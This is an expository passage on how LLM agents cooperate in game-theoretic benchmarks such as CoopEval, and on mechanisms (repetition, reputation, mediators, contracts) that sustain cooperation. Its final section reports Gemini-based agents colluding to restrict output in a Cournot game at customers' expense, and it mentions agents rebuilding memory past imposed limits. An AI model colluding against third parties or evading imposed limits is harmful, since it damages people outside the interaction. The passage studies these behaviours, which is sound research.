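Designers can also change the game so that cooperation is in the agents' interest, without making the agents less capable. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in the CoopEval benchmark. They used essentially the same four games as Liu and colleagues and told each agent to maximize its own points. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with explicit reasoning and one without. These six played in every possible combination.

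Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done before.

The third mechanism was a mediator that agents could let choose for them. In the benchmark's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for you, so you get the same as if you had defected yourself.

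The fourth mechanism was a contract that attached payments to actions. If a defector has to pay its partner 1.5 points, exploiting a cooperator earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. The agents proposed and voted on the terms for both mediators and contracts.

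In the table, scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earned more than average became more common.

| Mechanism | All six equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not simulated |
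| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not simulated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection for payoff eliminated the most cooperative model, GPT-4o. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with one another, and average scores rose almost to the maximum. But the simulation only chose among six existing models and did not introduce new agents built to exploit the others, as a competing developer might.

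Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the proof requires that another round be likely enough, and for reputation it uses the version that includes earlier partners' records. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which mechanism will work best with actual models.

The weak results for reputation in CoopEval suggest that the models made poor use of what they knew about one another. Adding the records of a partner's earlier partners lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23, and shorter records also went with higher scores in a further test on the prisoner's dilemma. But in the 2024 donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents improved less over the generations when they saw a shorter record. The results may differ because the models in CoopEval hardly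 rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Designers who control what agents are told about others therefore have to test whether the agents use that information as intended.

Less capable models did worse under these mechanisms. With mediators available and all six models equally common, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best choice but still chose at random in order to stay unpredictable, and so missed gains from cooperation.

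### If one developer removes a limit

Suppose every agent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs plays grim trigger and cannot tell which round is last, so each earns 30 points per game. If one developer lets its agent read the round number and defect in round 10, that agent earns 32 points against each of the others, and each of them earns 27 against it.

The other developers now have a reason to follow, because an agent that also defects in round 10 earns 28 points against the new agent instead of 27. Once everyone has switched, every agent earns 28, and the next developer can get 30 by having its agent defect from round 9. Each further step gains 2 points for the developer who takes it first. If developers keep moving defection earlier until it reaches round 1, every agent earns 10 points. They stop before then only if, for a developer, the drawbacks of another step outweigh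 the gain.

Memory can create the same temptation. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the longer history earned more than its short-memory partner. However, if only one side can remove its limit, cooperation may last until the final round, as in Halpern's example, where using memory lowers only one player's payoff.

Less sophisticated players do not always die out. In a 1993 model by the economist Dale Stahl, players differ in how far they reason about one another. A player who does not reason but happens to be committed to the right action earns as much as one who works it out, and earns more if reasoning reduces payoffs. Erik Mohlin found a related result in 2012. In his model, each player chooses the best reply to someone who reasons one step less, and under plausible conditions players who reason less survive alongside those who reason more.

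The snowdrift game illustrates how this can happen. Suppose getting home is worth 5 points and shovelling subtracts 4. A player who expects others to choose at random averages 2 points by shovelling and 2.5 by refusing, so it refuses. A player who thinks one step further expects a refusal and shovels, since 1 point is better than none. When the two meet, the simpler player earns 5 and the more sophisticated one earns 1. But simple players earn nothing from one another, so they cannot take over completely. The two kinds earn the same when two thirds of the population are simple. A player who thinks one step further still refuses, and earns the same as the simplest player.

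In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to any move, so all these reasoners defect. A simple player can survive among them only by defecting too, so the survival of less sophisticated agents does not guarantee that cooperation survives. The weaker models in CoopEval also did poorly when the game rewarded cooperation. In the population that selection produced under repetition, GPT-4o would score 0.64 and Qwen3-30B 0.62, against an average of 0.99.

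### Which limits someone can enforce

Whether a limit lasts depends on who controls it. Each developer controls its own agent's prompt, and other developers see only the agent's moves. A platform that hosts the game can set limits for every agent, either by showing them all the same three rounds of history, as Tewolde and colleagues did, or by keeping groups small. Group size matters because contributions almost disappeared when Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 64.

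An agent with limited memory could still rebuild a longer history if it can store notes elsewhere. Hyland and colleagues ask whether developers can restrict one ability, such as planning depth, without the agent compensating with other resources. A limit on access is easier to maintain because whoever holds the private mail can refuse to share it, however capable the agent is.

Contracts and mediators do not require looking inside agents. Whoever enforces a contract must observe each player's actions correctly and be able to collect the payment, but does not need to know how the agent reached its choice. All the players must also trust this third party. In CoopEval, enforcement was perfect and free.

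Mirroring agents also need an enforcer. Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could require AI agents to mirror people, giving the example of a carmaker programming its cars to let others merge. A regulator could test such agents by checking how they respond to contributions and to free-riding. Without a requirement, owners might be tempted to cheat. In the four-player game with doubled contributions, an owner whose mirror secretly stops contributing saves half a unit each round until the other players notice and respond. The simulation does not model this temptation, because its mirrors earn no payoffs of their own.

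### When the players' cooperation harms others

Sellers who hold back output to keep prices high are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied this with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In their Cournot game, a standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities, each of two agents earns its own output × (15 − their combined output).

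If each agent chooses its best reply to the other, both produce 5 units and earn 25 points. If they restrict output to 3.75 units each, both earn about 28. The profit on each unit rises from 5 to 7.5 because customers pay 2.5 more for it. If price falls linearly with output, the two sellers together gain about 6 points and their customers lose about 22.

Yao and colleagues' agents started at 5 units. In round 2, one of them cut its output to 4, and the other followed a round later. By round 5, both produced 3.75 units, the output that maximizes their joint profit. Yao and colleagues then had the opponent raise its output to 5.625 units, the best reply to 3.75. The agent responded by producing 5 units, and returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its output. As a known end approached, an agent raised its output to 4.5 units in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10.

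The instructions may explain part of this restraint. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues give for their other game, in which agents bid for a shared resource, recommends low bids and tells agents to punish anyone who exploits them. If the Cournot agents received similar advice, they did not devise the strategy themselves. When agents were told only to maximize their profit over many rounds, they changed their behaviour very slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

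Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they saw each agent's output but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. Without individual figures, an agent cannot tell which of the others stopped cooperating. A market operator could therefore make collusion harder by publishing only total output. Copying could also protect customers, because in Vega-Redondo's model, firms that copy their most profitable rival end up producing the competitive output.

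The mechanisms in CoopEval, by contrast, could help sellers collude. Tewolde and colleagues' proof covers any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, and customers are not players. In the Cournot game, a seller gains about 3.5 points by breaking an agreement to produce 3.75 units, so a contract with a larger penalty would keep both sellers to the agreement. Competition law forbids such contracts in many countries, but sellers who meet repeatedly may not need one. If each responds to a breach by producing 5 units in every later round, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as the chance of another round is at least about 53%.
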